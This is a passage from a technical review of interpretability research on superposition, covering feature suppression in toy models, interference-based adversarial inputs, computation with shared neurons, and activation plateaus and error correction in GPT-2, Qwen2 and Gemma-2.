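After normal training, the researchers added a penalty on B's output and trained the reading weights and biases further. In principle, the best response to this penalty is to shrink B's output to 1/17 of its size, which would leave strong and weak signals in the same order. In practice, training pushed most of B's scores below zero, where the ReLU returned 0 for almost every input. (A score here is a reading before the ReLU, including the bias.)

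The researchers then tried two repairs. One restored only B's bias to its value before the suppression. The other replaced B's ReLU with the absolute value, in case the signal survived in the size of the negative scores. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over 100 models.

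| Change to the suppressed model | AUROC | Squared error when B is present | Squared error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Restored bias | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |

On inputs that contain B, the two repairs look equally good, but the inputs without B show that the absolute value is much worse than guessing. To see why, suppose the suppressed bias is −0.5, B raises the score by 0.2, and A lowers it by 0.2.

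| Input | Score | ReLU | ReLU with the bias restored to 0 | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Neither | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A alone | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The scores are in the right order throughout, but the ReLU makes them all equal. Restoring the bias separates B from the others again. Taking the absolute value reverses the order, so the output is largest when A is present and B is not. In all 100 models, the absolute value was larger for every input with A alone than for any input with B alone.

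Changing the bias cannot reverse the order of any two scores, but it can change which scores the ReLU sets to zero. The AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815 because the ReLU had turned different scores into ties at zero, and restoring the bias undid the ties. Any inputs without B that already scored above inputs with B still did.

Interference from other features is one reason for such wrong orderings. With the bias restored, the AUROC was 0.946 for telling B alone from A alone. It fell to 0.840 when both sets of inputs also contained unrelated features and the task was to tell whether B had been added. On the ordinary mixture of inputs, a cut-off that allowed about 1% false positives detected only 35.5% of the inputs with B. The restored readings were also poor estimates of B's value, especially when A was present and cancelled part of it.

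The effect did not depend on A and B pointing in opposite directions. In models where their directions were at right angles, restoring the bias gave an almost identical AUROC of 0.811. With 16 features in four dimensions, every feature gets a lot of interference from the others.

Suppression had also changed the weights that read B. In a separate set of 30 models, the AUROC for detection was 0.853 before suppression. Restoring the bias alone brought the AUROC back to 0.820, and restoring the weights alone brought it only to 0.557. Restoring both recovered the original function exactly, because the activations had not changed.

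### Other activation functions and deeper damage

With a GELU output, by contrast, suppression reduced the output's typical size from 0.136 to 0.007 but barely changed its AUROC, which fell from 0.853 to 0.851. Restoring the bias made the output larger without improving the ranking. This is probably because a GELU keeps rising above its minimum near −0.75, so it compresses slightly negative scores without making them equal. The size of an effective activation can therefore be a poor guide to how much information it contains.

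The single-bias repair worked less well in more flexible networks. With an additional ReLU layer, it raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. The middle layer had changed during suppression, so the scores reaching the output were different too. In models that had learned all their weights before suppression, the repair raised the AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 originally.

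When the writing weights could also change during suppression, B's vector shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501. A further experiment suggests that interference, rather than the penalty on B, made the vector shrink. Starting from suppressed models, the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty or error term for B, and the vector still shrank to 0.0025. In an otherwise identical run where B was always absent from the input, the vector's length stayed at 0.2.

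B is independent of the other features in this model, so its interference only adds error to their readings. If the readings respond linearly and their weights stay fixed, the added error is proportional to B's variance and to the square of its vector's length. Training can reduce that error by shrinking the vector. Once reconstructing B no longer lowers the loss, training can remove the source of the interference instead of filtering out its effects. The outcome could differ for a correlated feature, since its interference may improve the other readings.

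Even then, some information about B survived. A linear probe on the activations did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508, but a nonlinear probe based on decision trees reached 0.718. Adding random noise a tenth as large as the typical activation before suppression reduced the nonlinear probe's AUROC to 0.506, so the remaining trace of B was too small to withstand much noise. These experiments used small networks with artificial inputs, and the paper does not claim that language models forget or hide features in the same way.

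### Inputs designed to cause interference

These models work because ordinary inputs activate few features at once, in combinations similar to those seen in training. An adversarial input breaks this pattern. It is an ordinary input with a small change, chosen to make the network give a wrong answer even though the correct answer has not changed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks had fewer dimensions than classes, so the class directions overlapped. In the linear version, one can calculate the small input change that is most effective at causing a wrong answer. It alters each input value according to how that input's direction overlaps with the difference between the right and wrong class directions.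 Many small changes to seemingly irrelevant inputs can add up to a wrong answer.

A standard search for adversarial inputs found changes very close to this prediction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random changes. Adding biases and ReLUs to the outputs made little difference. When there was a dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two dimensions, the share of inputs that the network classified correctly under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

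Such an attack would combine interference that is normally too small or too scattered to cross a threshold. In the earlier 10,000-dimensional example, about 13 active features with the right directions were enough to cause a false positive. Stevinson and colleagues' results fit this explanation but do not test it directly, because their main model has no threshold and they did not measure whether interference on ordinary inputs stayed below the thresholds in the ReLU version.

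They also found that models with similar arrangements of directions were vulnerable to the same attacks. When the classes had unrelated evidence, only 5% of attacks transferred to a model trained from a different random start, compared with 98% when the evidence followed a shared cycle of correlations, which led different models to nearly the same arrangement. When classes occurred in correlated pairs, the two directions in a pair ended up at right angles. Related words had overlapping directions in the Wikipedia experiment, but the task there was different. A classifier has to determine which of two correlated classes has more evidence, and overlap between their directions makes this harder.

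The pattern extended to image classifiers with several nonlinear layers. In one example, a change that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", as the overlaps between the class directions predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 in networks that had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, compared with 0.16 in networks that had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional networks were also less accurate (59% versus 89%). However, the correlation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.79, in networks without a narrow layer when stronger weight decay made their activations occupy fewer dimensions.

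Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not conclude that it is necessary. Other weaknesses may matter more in networks with plenty of capacity.

If interference makes models vulnerable to adversarial inputs, training against those inputs might reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* with 100 features in 20 dimensions, following earlier work by Gorton and Lewis. The adversarially trained models represented fewer features, and the ones they dropped tended to have more positive overlaps with the rest. This is weak evidence because Elimadi studied only sparsity levels at which the effect consistently appeared. His measure also sums signed overlaps, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

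In a second test, he made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. The design made this outcome likely. With a tenth of the features active, the adversarial change was about five times the value of an active weak feature, so it could swamp such a feature even without interference.

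## Experiments on small networks that compute with shared neurons

The autoencoders in the previous section only had to return the values they received. Each feature had its own output, so the output ReLU acted on one reading at a time. A network that computes more functions than it has neurons has to apply its nonlinearity to mixtures of features. Suppose one neuron helps to compute both ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.6, the neuron outputs 0.4, the same as if x₁ were 0.4 and x₂ were 0. Later layers cannot tell these cases apart from this neuron alone. Interference also occurs when only feature 1 is active, because whatever the neuron sends to the output for feature 1 also leaks into the output for feature 2.

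### Excitation and inhibition in the absolute-value network

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied computation with shared neurons by training a network to output the absolute value of each of its sparse inputs, which lie between −1 and 1. The network has a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, followed by an output layer with biases and another ReLU. They chose the absolute value because computing it requires the hidden ReLU. When they trained a similar network only to copy its inputs, its biases rose until the hidden neurons behaved linearly, so the hidden ReLU had no effect.

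Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, only 20 features could have a dedicated pair. When the features were rare enough, the network shared neurons among them, although neurons for the most important features often remained dedicated.

Elhage and colleagues traced how some of the shared neurons worked. In their illustration, one neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, and writes to the outputs for A and B with weights of ½ and 2. This gives each feature the right output, but A also strongly excites the output for B. A second neuron responds to A and inhibits that output. The table assumes an inhibition of −5 when A is 1. Other neurons would handle negative values of A and positive values of B.

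| Input | First neuron | Total at output A | Total at output B | Outputs after the ReLU | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A = 1, B = −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 1.25, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the first row, the inhibition is larger than the excitation, and the output ReLU removes the negative remainder. The inhibition therefore doesn't have to be exact, since anything beyond −4 gives the right answer when A is active alone. Weaker inhibition leaves a false positive. The uneven weights also limit interference with A, because B adds only 0.25 to A's output. When both features are active, however, the inhibition removes a real signal from B.

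Shi and colleagues point out that this establishes the mechanism only in the network that Elhage and colleagues inspected. The loss also could not show how much sharing helped, because making the features rarer changes the task. A fairer test compares a trained network with a solution that shares no neurons, using the same inputs for both.

### A linear term that looked like shared computation

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. They wanted a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. They compared the network with the simplest solution, which gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss, and its weights seemed to involve every feature. They called this "compressed computation"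 rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the trained network's solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should.

The network also had a residual connection. A fixed random matrix mapped each of the 100 features to a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The 50 neurons took their input from this space and added their output back to it, and the matrix's transpose then produced the network's outputs. The target was x + ReLU(x), so the residual connection was meant to supply x and the neurons were meant to supply ReLU(x). But the random directions overlapped slightly, so the residual connection also carried interference from each feature to the other outputs.

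Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that this changes what the neurons have to learn. Their task is equivalent to training a network without a residual connection on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M contains the overlaps between the directions with their signs reversed. In 1,000 dimensions, these overlaps have a typical size of about 0.03. The second term is linear, and producing it cancels the interference in the residual connection.

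This extra work produced the advantage. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. They also tested whether M only helped training find a good solution that would work without it. They took a network trained with M and trained it further on the clean target, and its loss immediately returned to the baseline.

A rough calculation suggests how an additional term can make a task easier. It assumes that the neurons respond only to positive features, because the trained neurons had mostly non-negative input weights. For one positive feature at a time, the target is then the linear map (I + M)x, where I is the identity matrix. Fifty neurons can reproduce this map in only 50 of its 100 dimensions. If M is zero, every dimension matters equally, and dropping half of them gives the same loss as ignoring 50 features. That loss is 0.083 per feature,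 after division by the probability that a feature is active. A symmetric M stretches some dimensions and shrinks others, so the network can drop the ones that matter least. If the entries of M have a typical size of 0.03, the loss falls to about 0.063, including the error from the mixing terms that the network does not compute for negative features.

The calculated best size of the entries is about 0.028. In Bhagat and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 dimensions in which I + M is largest. Still, the full mechanism remains unknown. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues constructed from M alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the published curves come from single training runs.

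The neurons in the original model therefore reduced interference by linear cancellation. The result gave no evidence that they computed more than 50 ReLUs.

### Changing the penalty on errors

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so the target was just ReLU(x). Each of the 100 features was active with probability 0.02, and neither the 50 neurons nor the outputs had biases. Training with squared error again produced a network that computed ReLU(x) for half the features and ignored the others.

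They then replaced squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes one large error more heavily relative to many small ones. An error of 1 in one output and errors of 0.1 in 100 outputs both give a total squared error of 1, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.01. Training on fourth powers should therefore favor small errors on every feature over large errors on some.

With squared error, the standard deviation of the error across features divided by the mean error was 0.999, as expected if half the features have almost no error and the rest have a large one. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, this ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046. Every tested exponent above 2, not just the fourth power, therefore made the error nearly equal across features.

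The fourth-power network gives each feature a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that respond to it. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's weights are about 0.34 to the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 to all others. When a single positive feature is active, the ReLU therefore sets every neuron outside its codeword to zero. But if feature A is 1, feature B is −1 and their codewords share a neuron, their inputs to that neuron cancel. Because A is spread over several neurons, it loses only part of its signal, about a fifth if its codeword has five neurons.

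To test whether codewords identify features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the values that one feature produced in its own neurons and placed them on the neurons of another feature with an equally long codeword. For every pair, the largest output then belonged to the second feature. The output layer therefore identifies a feature by which neurons are active, and the exact pattern of their values matters little. The test involves only one feature at a time, so it does not show how well the network separates features that are active together.

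A much simpler description also reproduces most of the network's performance. It uses only the list of codewords and three numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the outputs. The output weights come from the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard approximate inverse for a matrix with no exact inverse.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
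|---|---|
| Three numbers, with the trained network's codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, with the best designed codewords | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, with random codewords | 1.90 |
| 50 features served, constant output for the others | 26 |
| 50 features served, no output for the others | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

The designed codewords had small, even overlaps, and each neuron belonged to the same number of codewords. They did as well as the learned ones, so which neurons a feature uses seems to matter little as long as the overlaps are small. The solution resembles the random connections in Hänni and colleagues' AND construction, although the task and the guarantees are different. Sparse codewords may be specific to this task, since *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes dense circuits in a network trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs.

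Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in this dispute, so an independent check is valuable. Borobia and colleagues retrained the networks with each loss and applied a threshold to the outputs to detect active features. The network trained with fourth-power loss identified the exact set of active features in every trial with three active, in 84% of trials with four and in 43% with six. The network trained with squared error succeeded in only 49% of trials with a single active feature, which is consistent with it ignoring half of the features.

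Borobia and colleagues also found that the ReLU removed 48.6% of the neurons' inputs in the fourth-power network and 4.6% in the squared-error network. They conclude that the squared-error network is almost linear. But the low figure may simply reflect dedicated neurons, because a dedicated neuron receives a substantial negative input only when its own feature is negative.

### Shrinking every output to limit leakage

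The fourth-power network from the theory section returns active features at about 0.81 of their correct size. This scaling down also shrinks the leaks into the many absent features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim activated one feature at a time, the output rose with almost the same slope for all 100 features.

We can estimate how much shrinkage is worthwhile. Suppose that a single feature has the value 1 and that its own output is also 1. By the argument behind the Welch bound, the squares of its leaks into the other 99 outputs must add up to at least 1 on average, if the outputs are a linear reading of 50 neurons. Spread evenly, each leak is about 0.1. If the network now multiplies every output by a gain g, the total fourth-power error is

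(1 − g)⁴ + 99 × (0.1g)⁴

This is smallest at g = 0.82, close to the measured slope.

| Network | Error on the active feature | Each leak | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons, g = 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Shared neurons, g = 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.006 |
| Shared neurons, g = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 50 dedicated neurons, average | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

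The table also suggests why squared error did not lead to sharing. At the best gain for squared error, 0.5, shared neurons only match dedicated ones. Inputs with several active features probably make shared neurons worse, because the features collide in shared neurons but not in dedicated ones. With fourth powers, sharing lowers the loss by a factor of about 90 in this calculation. The measured factor of 28 is smaller, as expected when some inputs have several active features.

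The estimate also agrees with the errors that Borobia and colleagues measured. If each feature is active 1% of the time, it predicts a mean squared error of about 0.0012 for the shared solution and 0.00083 for the dedicated one, and they measured 0.00119 and 0.00083. By this usual measure, the shared solution, which serves every feature, is about 43% worse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's plot of the error for each feature makes the shared solution look better because it includes only inputs on which that feature is positive, which leaves out the leaks into absent features.

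A gain of 0.82 scales signal and interference equally, so it doesn't change their ratio, whereas a threshold can improve it. Multiplying by 1.22 in a later step undoes the gain, but it also returns the interference to its original size.

Attenuation therefore lowers the loss without making the features easier to distinguish. In an extreme case, Borobia and colleagues used gradient descent to minimize leakage alone, with nothing to keep the gains at 1. The leakage almost disappeared because the readings themselves shrank almost to zero. In 25 of 36 runs, at least one feature's gain became too small to restore by rescaling.

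The network may have relied on gain because its outputs, where the leaks appeared, were linear and had no threshold. The absolute-value network, by contrast, had an output ReLU that removed negative remainders. With an output ReLU and a bias of −0.1, the leaks in the first row of the table would vanish, and multiplying by 1.11 would restore the signal to 1. An MLP block in a transformer also adds its output to the residual stream without a final ReLU, so leaks from its shared neurons would stay in the stream until a later component cancelled them or removed them with a threshold.

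### From one layer to a language model

The result could be different in a language model. The choice of loss determined whether features shared the 50 neurons, but a language model's loss applies to its predictions, and no term in it compares a feature inside the model with a correct value. How much harm interference does depends on how later layers use the features. If those layers respond only above a threshold, small amounts of interference may do almost no harm while large amounts cause false positives. The effect would then be closer to a loss with an exponent above 2 than to squared error. This is a plausible reason to expect features in a language model to share neurons, but none of these experiments tests it.

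The experiments also did not cover deeper networks. If each of five successive layers returned 0.81 of its input signal and nothing compensated, only 0.35 of the original signal would remain. Larger weights could restore the signal, but they would also amplify the leaks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

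Larger versions of the one-layer network show signs of sharing. With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a random embedding in 500 dimensions, the relative spread of the errors was 0.06, far below the 0.999 of the dedicated solution. When the original 100 features were embedded in only 50 dimensions, the spread rose to 0.20, so the evidence for sharing was weaker when the inputs were in superposition. The researchers checked only the spread of errors in these networks and did not look for codewords. All the features were also independent, whereas related features in a language model could collide in shared neurons much more often.

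## Evidence from trained language models: weights and perturbations

Researchers don't have known features to compare against in language models, so they look for indirect signs of filtering. Neurons that filter with a threshold should have negative biases, which can be seen in the weights. If a model removes interference, a small disturbance to its activations should also have little effect on later layers.

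### Large weights and negative biases

Toy models handle superposition with large input weights and negative biases, so an MLP layer whose neurons have both may be doing the same. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for this combination in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

A ReLU neuron that ignores projections below t but still outputs 1 for a signal of 1 needs a weight of 1/(1 − t) and a bias of −t/(1 − t). Raising t towards 1 therefore requires both a larger weight and a more negative bias.

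| Threshold on the projection | Weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 1.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | −4 |

The second row is the pentagon from the original toy model. More interference calls for a higher threshold, and both numbers grow with it.

The weight statistics suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. The paper also found evidence for this by training classifiers that could use only a few neurons to detect a given feature. Many neurons in early layers responded to a large collection of unrelated phrases, and the model represented a compound such as "social security" with a combination of several such neurons. In the middle layers, features such as "this is Python code" seemed to have their own neurons, although the paper warns that its methods can't prove this.

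The weights alone are weak evidence of filtering, because neurons can have a negative bias for other reasons. A neuron that detects only the phrase "social security" could compute the AND of its two words, which requires a bias of −1 even if no directions overlap. For a three-word phrase, the bias would be −2 and the weight vector would have a larger norm. Since early layers detect many such phrases, they could have large weights and negative biases even if there were no interference to filter.

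A neuron's threshold depends on any constant component of the activation vector as well as on the bias. If such a component adds 2 to the neuron's input, a bias of −2.5 produces a threshold of only 0.5. A neuron in a model without biases, such as OLMo, can therefore still have a threshold. Finding it would require measuring the neuron's average input on real text, and in a gated layer, measuring it for both projections.

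### What a disturbance should do

Perturbation experiments avoid the problem of interpreting biases. The researcher changes the activation vector at an early layer, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures how much a later layer or the output changes.

According to the theory of error correction, a network that computes with superposed features has to suppress interference between layers. Suppose a model has 20,000 features in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, and that later neurons ignore an absent feature until its projection exceeds 0.5. The table shows the effect of adding a vector of length r.

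| Direction of the added vector | Largest projection onto an absent feature | Length at which it crosses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One absent feature | r | 0.5 |
| Equal mixture of two, at right angles | 0.71r | 0.71 |
| Random | about 0.14r | about 3.5 |

A random vector spreads its effect thinly over thousands of features, so it has to be about seven times as long as a vector along a single feature's direction before any absent feature responds. This predicts that real activations sit on an activation plateau, a region where small changes have little effect, and that a disturbance along a feature's direction leaves the plateau at a smaller size than a random one. The plateau need not be perfectly flat, because a threshold doesn't remove disturbances to features that are already present.

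### Plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested both predictions in GPT-2 Small. They rotated the last token's activation vector at an early layer in a random direction, keeping its length the same. They measured the effect with the KL divergence between the model's predicted next-token probabilities before and after the rotation.

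The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This is a large disturbance, since a vector rotated by 40° keeps 77% of its length along the original direction and gains a perpendicular component 64% as long as the original vector. When the starting point was instead a random vector, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

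Heimersheim cautioned that this could have a trivial explanation. A random starting point is a vector the model would never encounter, so the model may behave oddly there.

Measuring the effect with KL divergence also exaggerates the flatness. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that the KL divergence follows a step-like curve even when the disturbance comes right before the final linear map to token scores, where no layers remain to correct it. One reason is that the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so making the change ten times smaller makes its effect a hundred times smaller. When they instead measured the distance between activations in the last layer, the curve rose steadily at first and then sharply. GPT-2 therefore seems to weaken small disturbances without removing them. This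 is roughly what GELU neurons would do, since they pass small inputs at about half their size. By this measure, real activations still had larger plateaus than random ones, so the difference between them isn't an artifact of the KL divergence.

### A flaw in the test of directions

To test the second prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel needed feature directions. They didn't have these, so they used the direction from one real activation to another, which should involve a few hundred features instead of thousands. Moving in such a direction changed the output within a shorter distance than moving towards a random vector.

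Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from activation x to activation y is y − x, so moving along it subtracts part of x. This weakens every feature present in x, in addition to introducing new ones. They connect this with an earlier finding that removing an active feature has a much larger effect than doubling it.

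They therefore built directions that did not involve the original activation, using either the difference between two other real activations or the difference between two random vectors with realistic mean and covariance. They perturbed a middle layer of GPT-2 Small along these directions on about two million tokens. On average, the real differences had only a slightly larger effect than the random ones. Both had a much larger effect than directions drawn uniformly at random, so the overall spread of the activations matters a great deal. Almost any realistic direction will therefore seem to have an unusually large effect when compared with uniformly random ones.

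The correction doesn't fully explain the original result, because both of the original directions subtracted x. Lee and Heimersheim also averaged over all tokens, which can hide the shape of individual curves. Still, most of the evidence for the second prediction had disappeared, and Heimersheim added a note to the original report that he had become less confident in it. The correction concerned the choice of direction and did not undermine the evidence for plateaus around real activations.

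### Stable regions

If real activations sit on plateaus, there should be boundaries between the plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for these boundaries in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and measured how far the final activations moved.

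One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output stayed close to that of the first prompt until about the middle, then jumped to near that of the second and stayed there. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar ones probably share a region.

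When the measurement was repeated with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, models with random weights showed almost no jumps. The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. Models therefore learn the regions, since the architecture alone doesn't produce them.

As the output of Qwen2-0.5B crossed one boundary between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of gate projections in the last layer changed sign, so a single neuron's threshold doesn't define a stable region. Either most of these changes had little effect on the output, or they cancelled.

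It is less clear that the regions correspond to features. The pairs with the smoothest transitions consistently ended in the same token, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones. After only one layer, the activation at the last position still depends heavily on the last token, so the boundaries could separate tokens more than meanings.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. A later test of feature directions, described below, used a different kind of disturbance and did show a plateau in Gemma-2-9B.

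### The role of the MLP blocks

An experiment on GPT-2 Large traced the plateaus to the MLP blocks. The researchers again moved an activation along a path from its value on one prompt to its value on another, but held the outputs of either the attention or the MLP blocks at their average over the path. Freezing the attention outputs barely changed the curves, while freezing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus.

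The boundaries sharpened gradually from layer to layer. The MLP blocks were more sensitive to their input at a boundary than on either side, and the effects of successive blocks roughly multiplied. If each of ten blocks were 30% more sensitive at the boundary, their combined sensitivity there would be about 14 times as high, so the whole network can behave as if it had a sharp threshold even if no single layer has one.

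Layer normalization wasn't necessary for these curves, since the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed it produced almost the same ones. However, that model had learned most of its weights with normalization in place, and other parts may have taken over its role. In the ordinary model, the activation vectors became shorter near the boundary. Normalization then divides by a smaller σ, which magnifies any further change, so it could contribute to the boundaries in models that have it.

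These findings fit the theory, in which MLP neurons do the error correction. But they would also fit any other explanation in which MLP neurons respond nonlinearly to unusual inputs.

### Synthetic activations without plateaus

If thresholds on individual features create the plateaus, any activation made of a few true features should have a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds activations as a sparse sum of learned directions called latents. They took real activations from GPT-2 Small and replaced each active latent with a different one with the same value.

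In the simpler version, each replacement was about as rare as the original. In the structured version, the replacements also had about the same overlaps with the strongest latent as the originals. As a first test, Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations towards these synthetic ones and recorded where the output changed fastest.

| Target | Average distance at which the output changed fastest |
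|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| Structured synthetic activation | 21.7 |
| Simple synthetic activation | 24.8 |
| Random vector | 26.2 |

For comparison, a typical activation had a length of about 56. The structured activations came close to the real ones, which suggests that the overlaps between active latents matter. But the researchers again computed each direction by subtracting the original activation, so the flaw Lee and Heimersheim identified applies here too. The two synthetic versions also differed much less when the researchers measured progress as a fraction of the distance to the target.

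The second test started from the synthetic activations and moved them towards random vectors. Real activations had the largest plateaus. The structured synthetic activations had plateaus about as small as those of random vectors, and the simple ones had even smaller plateaus. The SAE's reconstruction error on real activations explained little of the difference.

This is evidence against the simplest explanation, in which each feature has its own threshold and the plateau is the sum of their effects. However, SAE latents may not be the model's features, in which case the test did not use the right components. Alternatively, a model may correct errors only around combinations of features that it has learned, and the replacements did not account for which latents occur together in real text.

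### A test for feature-specific error correction

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a model treats feature directions differently from other directions, which a plateau alone can't show. It compares a disturbance along one candidate feature direction with a disturbance along a mixture of two. If each feature has its own threshold, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, as in the earlier table, where the mixture had length 0.71 and the single direction 0.5.

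They describe the response of later layers to a disturbance v as

R(v) = F( w₁|f₁·v|^p + w₂|f₂·v|^p + … )

Here the fᵢ are directions of length 1, each weight wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to fᵢ, and F is some function of the total. The value of p describes how the effects along different directions combine. It doesn't describe how fast the response grows with the size of the disturbance, because F can take any shape.

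If a network is equally sensitive to two perpendicular directions, a disturbance split equally between them must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a disturbance along one of them to have the same effect.

| p | Size of an equal mixture relative to a single direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| Very large | 1.41 |

At p = 2, the model responds to the mixture exactly as it does to either direction alone. If we plot the size at which the plateau ends for every mixture, we get a circle, or an ellipse if one direction is more sensitive. When p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards at the mixtures, and for very large p it becomes a square or a rectangle, meaning the thresholds are fully independent.

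Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that error correction in superposition requires p to be above 2. With p = 2, the sum is a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitivities as there are dimensions, so it can't single out a larger number of feature directions. For example, if a disturbance of length 1 is projected onto the three directions in a plane, the squares of the projections add up to 1.5 whichever way it points, so the feature directions can't be identified from the response.

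A higher power p gives more weight to large projections and therefore favours disturbances that line up with a single feature. The power needed depends on how much the features overlap. In the plane, where the overlaps are as large as 0.5, the feature directions are the most sensitive only when p exceeds 4. When p is between 2 and 4, the directions halfway between them are more sensitive. Overlaps are usually far smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a p only slightly above 2 can be enough to make a feature direction more sensitive than a mixture of two.

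### Measuring the exponent

The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the last token's activation at layer 2, without changing its length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They took the median over 30 short texts. They defined the plateau as ending when this distance reached half of the maximum that the less responsive of the two directions could produce.

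They tested three kinds of candidate feature directions:

- Contrastive directions are average differences between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33 of them, for 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages.
- MELBO directions come from an optimization that searches for the directions with the largest effect on later layers.
- SAE directions belong to the 33 most active latents of an existing autoencoder.

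There were also three kinds of control: principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most; random directions with no preferred orientation; and averages of 30 differences between randomly paired activations. These averages were the most demanding control. They are built the same way as the contrastive directions, except that no concept connects the pairs.

The researchers removed the part of each direction that lay along the original activation, so a given rotation weakens that activation by the same amount for every direction. This avoids the flaw in the earlier test. They also discarded pairs of contrastive directions that overlapped by 0.1 or more, which left 318 pairs.

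| Direction type | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

All three kinds of candidate have an average p above 2, and the controls are close to 2. The evidence is strongest for the contrastive directions, while the interval for MELBO almost includes 2. The effect is small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only 5% larger than a single direction.

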